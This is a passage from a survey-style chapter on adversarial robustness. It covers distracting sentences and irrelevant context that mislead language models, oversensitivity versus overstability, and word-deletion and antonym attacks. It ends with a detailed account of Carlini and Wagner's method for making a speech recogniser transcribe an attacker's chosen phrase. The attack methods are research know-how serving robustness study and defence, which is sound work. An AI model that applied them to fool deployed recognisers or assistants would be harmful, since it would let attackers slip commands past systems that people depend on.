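Language models have since replaced these systems, and researchers now put the distracting text into the prompt. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) made altered versions of 100 easy school maths problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added, such as a remark about somebody's shoe size. They checked by hand that the sentences did not affect the solutions. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, was prompted to write out its reasoning. It solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered versions, but it solved every altered version for only 6% of the problems. AddOneSent and AddSent scores differ for the same reason, but the gap is larger here because Shi and colleagues tried many more sentences on each problem.

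Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem (63.1%) than when it was on another topic (80.7%). Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the majority answer of 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

Single sentences of this kind no longer reduce strong models' accuracy much. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave the hardest of these problems to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that write out long working before they answer. All three stayed accurate however long they reasoned. The researchers therefore wrote distractors that invite a calculation. A prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, then gives up to five puzzle-like statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly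 every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on prompts with five distractors was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. R1 showed this pattern only when it chose its own length, so its confusion may have caused the longer reasoning rather than resulted from it. Opus 4's accuracy also fell with longer reasoning when the researchers set the length. Remarks about philosophy or psychology, which offer nothing to calculate, lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

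Reasoning helps models handle distractors in other settings. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that on maths problems in Bangla with added distractors, reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and ordinary models lost up to 40.7, but the reasoning models used about five times as many tokens.

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) also searched for harmful sentences, as Jia and Liang did. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, they adapted a method for finding jailbreaks. One language model rewrote maths problems until DeepSeek V3 got them wrong. Of 574 successful rewrites, 114 also fooled DeepSeek R1, a stronger and more expensive model, but only 60% of those 114 kept the original problem's meaning. From the rewrites that did, Rajeev and colleagues extracted three sentences that can follow any problem, including "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives". With these added, R1's error rate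 on 225 problems rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. That is about seven more problems, counting a problem as failed if any of the three sentences misled the model. Separately, the sentences multiplied R1's errors by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0, so one had no effect. The length of 16.2% of R1's responses also more than doubled, which costs whoever runs the model money even when the answer is right.

### Longer and less relevant context

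Real prompts now often contain whole documents and old conversations. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added such material to eleven test sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, averaged 77.8 with nothing added, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with a random chat and 48.0 with text written by a language model to resemble the question. These are harmonic means, which low scores pull down sharply. The ordinary average fell less, from 80.2 to 57.0.

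The drop in scores varied widely between question sets. With the question-like text, Gemini's score on competition maths fell only from 87.7 to 83.2, but on two sets of questions that require combining several documents it fell from 84.0 to 33.0 and from 87.3 to 37.4. Those two sets are the most similar to SQuAD. Lee and colleagues describe filtering out distractors that would have helped the model. Jia and Liang's workers checked for the opposite fault, a sentence that supports a second answer. Without such a check, some of the lost points may come from questions that the added text made ambiguous.

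Logic problems allow tighter control, because the experimenter can generate rules that have no bearing on the conclusion. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) added up to 128 irrelevant rules to a problem requiring a four-step deduction, using made-up names that were meant not to occur in the deduction. Only some of the sixteen models lost accuracy, and they did so at high numbers of rules. In *QMFOL* (2026), 20 distracting rules lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B by 26.39%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lost much less. A control experiment indicated that the loss came mainly from the distractors and hardly at all from the extra length.

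Training against distraction has produced better results since 2017. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that training on maths problems with strong distractors also helped on problems unlike those in training. Lee and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for picking out the useful information as well as for correct answers. Its average score with random documents as distractors rose from 35.7 to 55.5, compared with 38.1 when they rewarded only correct answers. With question-like distractors, it rose only from 24.6 to 33.4. The training data contained the same kinds of distractor as the test data, though from other sources, so this test was easier than the one BiDAF failed.

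Average accuracy can also stay the same when large gains on some questions cancel large losses on others. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question. Average accuracy on four benchmarks changed by at most 2.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.9 for the newer GPT-5.5. To measure the change for each question, they asked it 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without. In the table below, instability is the average size of these changes, whatever their direction, and the last column gives the average loss among the 10% of questions that suffered most. Both figures exclude an estimate of what chance alone would produce. The results in the table are for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with the models' reasoning mode switched off.

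| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Loss in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Longer passages tended to make the models less stable, and more reasoning partly offset this. Nobody had chosen the made-up words to do harm, so a search like AddAny's would presumably find worse ones. The failures also differed from those of 2017, when AddSent's sentences misled one system after another because all the systems matched words. With meaningless text, the changes for individual questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models, so a question that one model starts getting wrong is no more likely than any other to become a problem for another model.

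## Oversensitivity and overstability as opposite failures

Jia and Liang used the word "overstability" to contrast the weakness behind their distracting sentences with the weakness that adversarial images exploit. Their comparison looks like this:

| | Image classification | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | A picture | "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880." |
| Similar input | The same picture with faint noise | "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." |
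| Meaning | Same | Different |
| Model's mistake | Treats the two as different | Treats the two as the same |
| Weakness | Oversensitivity | Overstability |

### Definitions

Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, and o(x) the answer a person would give. Take an input that the model gets right, so that f(x) = o(x), and alter it to x′. The two failures are then

oversensitivity: f(x′) ≠ f(x), although o(x′) = o(x)

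overstability: f(x′) = f(x), although o(x′) ≠ o(x)

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues gave definitions of this kind for images in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). Tramèr and colleagues added that the change must stay within a norm bound and that, for overstability, a person must still be able to give x′ some label.

In both cases the model is wrong about x′. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same x′ can illustrate either failure, depending on which input one compares it with. This explains why the attack with distracting sentences can be classified either way. Adding the sentence about Jeff Dean to a paragraph changes the system's answer but not a person's, which is oversensitivity by the definition above. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, group the attack with others of that type. Jia and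 Liang instead compared the added sentence with one that really answers the question. The systems failed to tell those two sentences apart, as a person would, which is overstability.

Testing within a norm ball can detect only oversensitivity. The standard score compares the model's answer on each altered image with the original label, so any change from a correct answer counts as an error. A model that labels a 3 correctly throughout the ball gets a perfect score, even if some δ has turned the 3 into a 5. Detecting overstability requires inputs whose right answer has changed, and someone has to confirm the change. This usually takes human labellers for images, but for text a simple rule, such as inserting "not", can often reverse the meaning.

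### Edits that should and should not change a reply

*Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) uses rule-based edits to test dialogue systems for both failures. Its Should-Not-Change edits preserve the meaning of the conversation so far, so the system's reply should stay much the same. Its Should-Change edits reverse the meaning of a sentence, so the old reply should no longer fit.

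Their main system, VHRED, is a recurrent network trained on a million technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system to write the next reply in a conversation. Activity F1 measures how well the technical verbs in its reply, such as "install" and "download", match those in a person's reply to the unaltered conversation, even when VHRED receives an edited one. The score should therefore hold steady after a Should-Not-Change edit and fall after a Should-Change edit. The last column of the table shows the score after Niu and Bansal trained VHRED on the same type of edit.

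| Edit | Example | Score should | Ordinary training | Training on the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.94 | |
| Swap neighbouring words | "want you to go" → "want to you go" | Hold | 6.10 | 6.47 |
| Drop common words | "ate the carrot" → "ate carrot" | Hold | 5.49 | 6.23 |
| Add grammar errors | A verb in the wrong tense | Hold | 5.60 | 5.93 |
| Replace words with synonyms | "bought a bike" → "purchased a bicycle" | Hold | 5.38 | 6.39 |
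| Generate a paraphrase | "How old are you" → "What's your age" | Hold | 4.25 | 5.89 |
| Add negation | "I want" → "I don't want" | Fall | 6.06 | 5.01 |
| Insert an antonym | "install" → "uninstall" | Fall | 5.85 | 5.43 |

Generated paraphrases lowered VHRED's score the most, from 5.94 to 4.25. A separate network wrote them, and people rated their quality at 3.26 out of 5 on average, so part of the drop may reflect information lost in paraphrasing. Negation did not lower the score, which suggests that VHRED made little use of the word "not".

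The evidence for overstability is weaker than it looks in the table, though. The scores are very low even before the edits, and an average over the whole test set is weak evidence about single replies. The replies did change. After negation, their average similarity to VHRED's original replies was 0.69, about the same as after word swaps (0.71). Niu and Bansal also assumed that each reversal made the old reply wrong, but if "I tried rebooting" becomes "I didn't try rebooting", advice to check the network cable may still be good.

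Training against overstability needs a different loss. For a Should-Not-Change edit, one can simply pair the altered conversation with the original reply and train as usual. Doing the same for a Should-Change edit would teach the mistake, and nobody had written a correct reply to the altered conversation. Niu and Bansal therefore used the original reply as an example of what to avoid. With t for the original reply, s for the original conversation and a for the altered one, they in effect minimised

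−log P(t | s) + max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s))

The first term is the ordinary loss, which makes the reply probable after the original conversation. The second, the max-margin loss, is zero once the reply's log-probability is lower after the altered conversation by at least the margin M, set to 0.1. Suppose the log-probability of a reply is −20.00 after the original conversation and −19.98 after the negated one. The penalty is then 0.12, and training can remove it by lowering the second log-probability to −20.10. This margin requires the reply to be at least about 10% more likely after the original conversation than after the altered one.

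This training lowered the score after negation to 5.01 and left the score on unaltered conversations almost unchanged, at 6.07. But it teaches the network which reply to avoid without showing it a better one. When people compared 100 pairs of replies to unaltered conversations, they preferred the ordinary VHRED in 41% of cases and the version trained on negation in 34%. Training on all five Should-Not-Change edits together worked better, and people preferred that version to the ordinary one by 49% to 28%.

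Niu and Bansal also studied DynoNet, an agent that exchanges messages with a copy of itself. Each copy has a private list of entries, and the two must find the one entry on both lists. At each turn, an agent either writes a message or picks an entry, and a wrong pick only wastes time. The pair succeeded in 94% of ordinary games. When random words replaced everything in the messages, they still succeeded in 82%, evidently by picking entries until they hit the right one. When random words replaced everything except the names of entities, such as schools and companies, they succeeded in 95%, which showed that the agents had ignored the rest of the messages. Misleading names lowered the success rate to 77%, below the rate with entirely random messages.

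This is a fairly efficient way for two copies of the same agent to play, but it would be a serious fault in an agent that talks to people, who might mention a school to rule it out.

### Deleting or replacing the words that matter

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested overstability by deleting as many words as they could without changing the model's answer. Their method, input reduction, ranks words by how far the model's confidence in its answer falls when each is removed, much as TextFooler later did. It deletes the least important word, recomputes the ranking and repeats until the next deletion would change the answer. A beam search over several deletion orders finds shorter inputs, and a gradient estimate like HotFlip's saves most of the computation.

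One SQuAD passage reports that Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. The system correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with 78% confidence. When the question was cut to "did", the system gave the same answer with 91% confidence. The shortened SQuAD questions averaged 2.3 words. In SNLI, which uses sentence pairs, the shortened second sentences averaged 1.5 words.

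People could not do the same. Their score on a sample of SQuAD questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7 when they saw only the reduced versions. For SNLI pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first, their accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7%. They picked a reduced question over one with randomly deleted words only 54% of the time.

The reduction often removed essential information early. In one example, a passage says where two football teams practised, and the question asks where the Broncos did. The first word removed was "Broncos", which made it impossible to tell which team the question was about. The system's confidence still stayed at around 90% until only "Where did practice Super?" was left, and fell to 50% or below when "Where" was removed too. Feng and colleagues also gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a model with a different design, and it produced the same answer for 81.3% of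 them.

A question reduced to "did" has no clear right answer, but the systems had to give one, and the most likely answer from the passage is a reasonable guess. Their high confidence is harder to justify. Feng and colleagues therefore trained the models further to spread probability evenly over the possible answers when given reduced inputs. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall (77.4 before and 78.0 after on SQuAD), and the average reduced question grew to five words. The question about Astor's money now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", which the model answered with 52% confidence.

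Welbl and colleagues avoided the problem of meaningless questions by replacing words to make a different, readable question. They attacked systems that could decline to answer, including a BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset with more than 43,000 questions that the passage does not answer. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, the model correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", it gave the same answer with 99% probability.

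For an attack to count, the altered question x′ had to make the old answer ŷ more probable than before:

P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x)

This is stricter than the definition of overstability, which only requires the answer to stay the same. The search replaced either names with others of the same type or ordinary words with others of the same part of speech. It made at most six replacements per question and tried up to 256 candidates at each step, for a maximum of 7,680 queries. Replacing names succeeded for 54.7% of the questions that BERT had tried to answer, and replacing ordinary words succeeded for up to 95%.

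Welbl and colleagues then inspected 100 successful attacks of each type. When the attack changed names, 84% of the altered questions were well formed and needed a different answer or none. When it changed ordinary words, only 51% were valid. Many of the others were incoherent, such as "Who built the monks?", and 15% still had the original answer. If these samples are typical, both attacks found valid examples for a little under half of the questions, and the gap between 54.7% and 95% comes mostly from invalid questions.

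Adding randomly altered questions to the training data, with "no answer" as the label, cut the success rate of name-replacement attacks from 54.7% to 18.9%. The overall F1 score stayed at 76.5, but the score on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2 while the score on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0 to 80.7. Some of the improvement therefore came from the model declining to answer more often. Still, the same kind of training raised BERT's score against AddSent from 66.0 to 70.3, which supports Jia and Liang's view that their attack exploited overstability.

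### The trade-off in images

A model can be too sensitive or too stable, and fixing one failure may cause the other. There is good evidence that norm-based defences do this in image models.

Jacobsen and colleagues first showed how stable an ordinary classifier can be, using a network that can run backwards. The network turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, uses 1,000 of them, one for each class, to choose a label, and ignores the rest. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The network misclassified 29.5% of photographs, about as many as common designs do. A gradient-based version of the attack had a similar effect on an ordinary network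 that cannot run backwards.

They traced the problem partly to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. But these changes were unlimited in size, so they are not evidence of what happens inside a norm ball.

Tramèr and colleagues supplied the link to norm-based defences. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change to x that makes a person give it a different label, and call the result x₂. Since no simple norm matches human judgment, there is usually also an image x₁ that is further from x than ε* but keeps the original label, such as a slightly shifted copy. A defence has to choose a radius ε:

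- If ε is below ε*, the defence gives no protection at x₁, and the model may be oversensitive there.
- If ε is above ε*, the defence forces the model to give x₂ its old label, so the model is overstable there.

No choice of ε solves both oversensitivity and overstability. Edit distance has the same problem with text, since changing "not" to "now" is a smaller edit than changing "film" to "movie", even though the first changes the meaning and the second doesn't.

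The hand-drawn digits are the clearest case of a robustness guarantee producing overstability, since a certified classifier agreed with people on only 12% of them. Automatically generated images confirmed the pattern on a larger set of models. The method found the nearest training image of a different class, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. On 100 such images with an L-infinity budget of 0.4, the certified classifier kept the original label for 96% and agreed with people on 63%.

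The more robust models also did worse than an undefended one. With a budget of 0.3, the undefended network gave the same label as people on 33% of the images whose label had changed, while the network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained for that budget did so on none. The sample was small, because the automatic edits had clearly changed the label on only 21 of 100 images. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against a range of budgets, and agreement with human labels fell as the budget grew. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

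All these experiments used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. The argument is about norms. A model that matched human judgment everywhere would be neither oversensitive nor overstable.

### The trade-off in text

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested whether the trade-off carries over to text. They called oversensitive errors "fickle" and overstable ones "obstinate". They looked for fickle errors by replacing words with synonyms, and for obstinate ones by replacing a single word with its antonym in sentence pairs where this was likely to change the right answer. In one pair, BERT correctly judged that the second sentence, "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles", followed from the first. When "Employers" became "employee", it gave the same answer with 99.5% confidence.

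They compared ordinary training with three defences. Two, SAFER and adversarial training with the A2T attack, train only against synonyms. SAFER replaces words at random throughout training. The third defence, balanced training, is their own. The table shows accuracy and attack success rates on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs. RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
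|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT | SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made both models much harder to fool with synonyms and somewhat easier to fool with antonyms. Antonym errors rose similarly, by about five points, on a set of duplicate questions. This looks like the trade-off in images, but it is milder and less consistent. A2T training cut synonym errors by more than a third with hardly any change in antonym errors. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of inserting antonyms, they found a trade-off on the duplicate questions but no significant one on MNLI.

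The antonym figures also depend on the unchecked assumption that replacing a word with its antonym changes the right answer. Some antonyms leave it unchanged. For example, changing "great" weather to "bad" may not matter if the second half of the sentence settles the question. A model that then keeps its answer is right but is counted as fooled. Part of SAFER's higher antonym rate could therefore come from correct answers.

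Balanced training improved both figures compared with ordinary training, which is the best evidence that text models don't have to exchange one failure for the other. Its more successful version adds a penalty based on distances inside the model, where x_s is the text with synonyms and x_a the text with an antonym:

max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

The penalty is zero when the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version by at least m. Niu and Bansal's loss sets a similar margin between two probabilities. The attacker's rules help by generating examples of both kinds automatically, which they cannot easily do for images. The drawback is less protection against synonyms than SAFER gives.

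The same model can have both failures for the same reason. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, deleted 40% of the words from student essays, and the score from one automatic grader changed by less than 1%. Adding three words to a 350-word essay could shift a score by 50 percentage points. The graders based their scores on a few words with little regard to context, so the effect of an edit depended far more on whether it touched those words than on what it did to the essay.

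### Small prompt edits in current language models

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) looked for both failures in language models that write code. They took 50 programming exercises from LeetCode and altered each description in up to ten steps. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 11,853 programs. Ismailov and Asanova ran every program on the tests for the original exercise, so a pass means the model had solved the original problem, whatever the altered description asked for.

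In one series, each step deleted 10% of the remaining words. On average, 85% of the programs still passed, close to the rate for unaltered descriptions. The paper gives the total deleted as 90%, but ten such steps leave about 35% of the words. The function's name often revealed the task, and replacing it with a neutral name lowered the median pass rate to 65%. It is debatable whether passing is a failure here, because a programmer who recognised a well-known exercise from fragments might also solve it.

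Changing "maximum" to "minimum" is a better test of overstability. After such edits, 46% of the programs still solved the original problem, or 34% when the function name was neutral. The paper counts the other 54% as having reacted to the change, which is generous because a program can fail the old tests without solving the new problem. However, an unchanged function name could contradict the altered description, and a person might then mistake the edit for a typo. The reasoning models were no better than the others at detecting these edits.

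*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence of oversensitivity. It tested 23 models on questions that a language model had rewritten, either with synonyms or with the same words in a different sentence structure. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average, and new sentence structures lowered it by 1.64. Larger models did not consistently lose less accuracy. GPT-5-mini lost 9.3 points to synonyms, while the much weaker Gemma 3 1B lost 2.7, though Gemma scored only 38.8% and so had less accuracy to lose.

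The figure for synonyms probably overstates oversensitivity. In one published example, the correct answer to a question about an idea of the psychologist Abraham Maslow is changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory well might hesitate, because the edit removes its usual name. Changing only the sentence structure keeps such names intact, so the loss of 1.64 points is better evidence that the models are sensitive to wording alone.

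Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, measured sensitivity prompt by prompt. They wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, had one model, Qwen-plus, respond to all 132,000 prompts, and had another model score the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had scores that varied less across variants (R² = 0.70). This is partly because scores that average 95 on a scale ending at 100 have little room to vary. Specialised terms and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast", were also more common in the stable, high-scoring instructions. An automatic rewriter that added such wording cut the variance by 40.7% on coding tasks.

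Neither of the 2026 studies included edits that should have changed the answer, so their results cannot show whether a model with steadier scores is better at recognizing rewording or just less responsive to changes in the prompt.

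## Making a speech recogniser transcribe a chosen phrase

Attacks on speech avoid the main obstacle to attacking text, because an attacker can make very small changes to a recording. A digital recording is a series of whole numbers, usually between −32,768 and 32,767, and the attacker can raise or lower each one by 1 or 2. The gradient methods developed for images should therefore have carried over to speech almost unchanged.

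Making a recogniser transcribe a chosen phrase was difficult because its output can be any string of letters instead of one label from a fixed list. DeepSpeech, the recogniser in the best-known attack, has 28 possible symbols at each of 50 steps a second, which allows about 10⁷² sequences for one second of sound. The attacker also doesn't know which moment of the recording should produce which letter. Finally, the network outputs only probabilities, and a separate search step, the decoder, turns them into a transcription.

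Causing any error at all is much easier, but it is usually of little use to an attacker. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, noted that an attacker gains nothing when a recogniser writes "test sentense" for "test sentence". *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) added that a random error cannot make a voice assistant carry out a command. Attacks therefore came to aim, usually, for an exact phrase of the attacker's choice. But someone who wants to evade moderation or keyword search only needs the transcription to be wrong, as Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TransferBreaker*.

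### Similar-sounding phrases and single words

The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate, the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct transcription. It changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, replaced it with a smooth substitute:

Houdini loss = P(γ > s(y) − s(ŷ)) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

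Here y is the correct transcription, ŷ the recogniser's output, s the network's score for each, ℓ the word error rate, and γ a random number from the standard normal distribution. The first factor changes smoothly with the scores, which gives the attacker a gradient. Suppose half the words in the output are wrong, so ℓ is 0.5. If the two scores are equal, the factor is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. If the wrong output scores 2 higher than the correct transcription, the factor is 0.98 and the loss is 0.49, almost equal to the word error rate.

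In untargeted attacks at the lowest noise level tested, Houdini produced a word error rate 2.3 times as high as that of an attack using the recogniser's ordinary training loss. About 100 listeners compared altered clips with the originals and could tell them apart 53.73% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Chosen phrases were much harder to produce. Cisse and colleagues altered a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" to make the recogniser transcribe it as the similar-sounding "a green thank saint frenzier", but the output was "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different from the recording, the output was wrong but did not resemble the target.

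Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a small network that recognises single words rather than sentences. It sorts one-second clips into spoken commands such as "yes", "no" and "stop", so the attacker again had a short list of labels. Like most recognisers of the time, the network first converted the waveform into frequency features. The researchers believed that there was no efficient way to compute a gradient through this step, so they used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the network's confidence in each word. Alzantot also used this kind of algorithm on film reviews. For speech, the random changes are noise in the lowest 8 bits of a 16-bit reading, so no reading moves by more than 255 steps.

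The attack was run on 500 clips, with each of nine other words as the target in turn. It succeeded in 87% of cases within the 500-round limit, with a median time of 37 seconds. When 23 people labelled successful examples, 89% of their answers were the original word and only 0.6% were the attacker's target, so most of the examples were valid.

### Scoring a phrase without knowing its timing

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech with full access to its parameters. DeepSpeech cuts a recording into 50 frames per second and computes frequency features for each. A recurrent network then gives every frame a probability for each letter, the space and a "blank" symbol.

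The recordings used for training come with transcriptions but without timings. DeepSpeech therefore uses a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which considers every way of spreading a phrase over the frames. Two rules turn a sequence of symbols into text:

1. Merge neighbouring symbols that are the same.
2. Delete the blanks.

With "–" for the blank, the sequence "a a b – – b" becomes "a b – b" and then "a b b". Without the blanks, the two b's would have merged into one. Any sequence as long as the recording that reduces to a phrase in this way is an alignment of that phrase. The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, one for each frame, and the probability of a phrase is the sum over all its alignments:

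CTC loss = −log (sum of P(π) over all alignments π of the phrase)

For example, suppose a clip has only two frames, and in each the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6.

| Alignment | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|
| a a | 0.16 | a |
| a – | 0.24 | a |
| – a | 0.24 | a |
| – – | 0.36 | (nothing) |

The text "a" has a total probability of 0.64, so its loss is 0.45. A greedy decoder takes the most probable symbol in each frame, gets two blanks and outputs nothing, even though "a" is the more probable text. A beam-search decoder follows several alignments at once and can find "a". Real recordings have too many alignments to list, but a standard algorithm computes their total probability efficiently.

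An attacker can use the CTC loss with the chosen phrase, just as training uses it with the correct one. This works because the loss gives one number for a whole phrase, requires no timing information and has a gradient.

### Lowering the limit step by step

Let x be the recording, δ the perturbation and t the chosen phrase. Carlini and Wagner solved

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t) subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

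where dB is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the largest reading. The limit τ is therefore an L-infinity budget, expressed in decibels relative to the loudest point of the recording. At −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth.

The attack starts with a generous limit on the perturbation's peak and searches until DeepSpeech outputs the chosen phrase. It then lowers the limit, continues from the perturbation it has found, and repeats this until it can no longer succeed. It lowers the limit gradually because minimising the peak directly tends to make the search oscillate around a solution. Each search takes up to 5,000 gradient steps and adjusts the whole recording at once. The attack computes the gradient back to the waveform, including through the frequency features that had led Alzantot and his co-authors to give up on gradients.

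The test used 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech, with ten randomly chosen wrong phrases for each. An attack counted as successful only if the output matched the phrase exactly, and every attack succeeded. The average perturbation was −31 dB relative to the recording, meaning its peak amplitude was about 3% of the recording's, and 95% of the perturbations fell between −15 dB (18%) and −45 dB (0.6%). Each extra character in the chosen phrase required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. One example took about an hour to make on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each if the attacker made ten at the same time.

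The CTC loss leads to more distortion than necessary. If DeepSpeech already outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", the loss still falls as the A becomes more certain, although only the X needs to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage, which applies the loss from their image attack to every frame. This loss is zero once the target symbol scores highest. It needs a target symbol for each frame, and trying every alignment would take too long, so the second stage keeps the alignment found by the first. It also gives each frame its own weight c, because some characters are harder to produce than others and a single weight would have to be large enough for the hardest.

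The second stage lowered the average distortion from −31 to −38 dB, which cuts its peak amplitude by more than half. But the result is only certain to work against a greedy decoder. The new loss makes the wanted symbol score highest in every frame, and the two-frame example shows that this isn't enough for a decoder that combines alignments. With beam search, the output was often closer to the chosen phrase than to the original, but not an exact match.

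The same method also achieved some more unusual goals:

| Goal | Average perturbation | Peak compared with the recording's |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Chosen phrase, fixed alignment, greedy decoder | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 characters per second of speech | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Chosen phrase in classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| No transcription at all | Below −45 dB | Under 0.6% |

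DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second, since it reads one symbol from each frame. A phrase at this rate has only one alignment, and it can't contain a double letter because there is no frame left for the blank between the two letters. The music clips contained no speech, so the attack had to create every letter from other sounds, and it needed up to 20,000 steps.

Silence was the easiest target, because the recogniser only has to output a blank or a space for every frame. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer recordings were easier to turn into a given phrase. A long recording contains many sounds, and the attacker can silence the ones that don't fit, whereas a short recording requires adding new ones.

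These altered files worked only when fed directly into DeepSpeech, and playing them through a loudspeaker removed the effect.

### Why a single gradient step failed

The linear explanation of adversarial examples implies that speech should be very easy to attack, because five seconds of audio contain 80,000 samples and tiny changes to them can add up. Carlini and Wagner tested this with the fast gradient sign method.

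They started from a recording and measured the CTC loss for the chosen phrase along two straight lines. One followed the sign of the gradient, and the other led to an adversarial example they had already found. At first the loss fell faster along the gradient direction, as the linear account predicts, but it soon levelled off. Along the other line it kept falling until it reached a solution. DeepSpeech output the chosen phrase only when the loss was below 10, and the loss never fell that low along the gradient direction. They attributed this to the frequency features and the recurrent network, which applies non-linear functions repeatedly as it moves through the frames.

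DeepSpeech was far from linear over the distance the attack had to cover. This defeated the single-step attack, but the many-step attack still succeeded every time, which is good evidence that adversarial examples do not depend on a model being nearly linear.

The failure of a single-step attack to produce a chosen phrase is weaker evidence against the linear account of images. The fast gradient sign method became known for causing untargeted errors, and it caused them in DeepSpeech too. A chosen phrase is much harder to produce, because the right symbol has to score highest in every frame at once, and a single step uses only the gradient at the starting point. Nafez and colleagues still use a linear approximation to explain untargeted errors in much newer recognisers, although their own attack takes many steps. Carlini and Wagner described their evidence as preliminary.

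### Chosen words in translations and summaries

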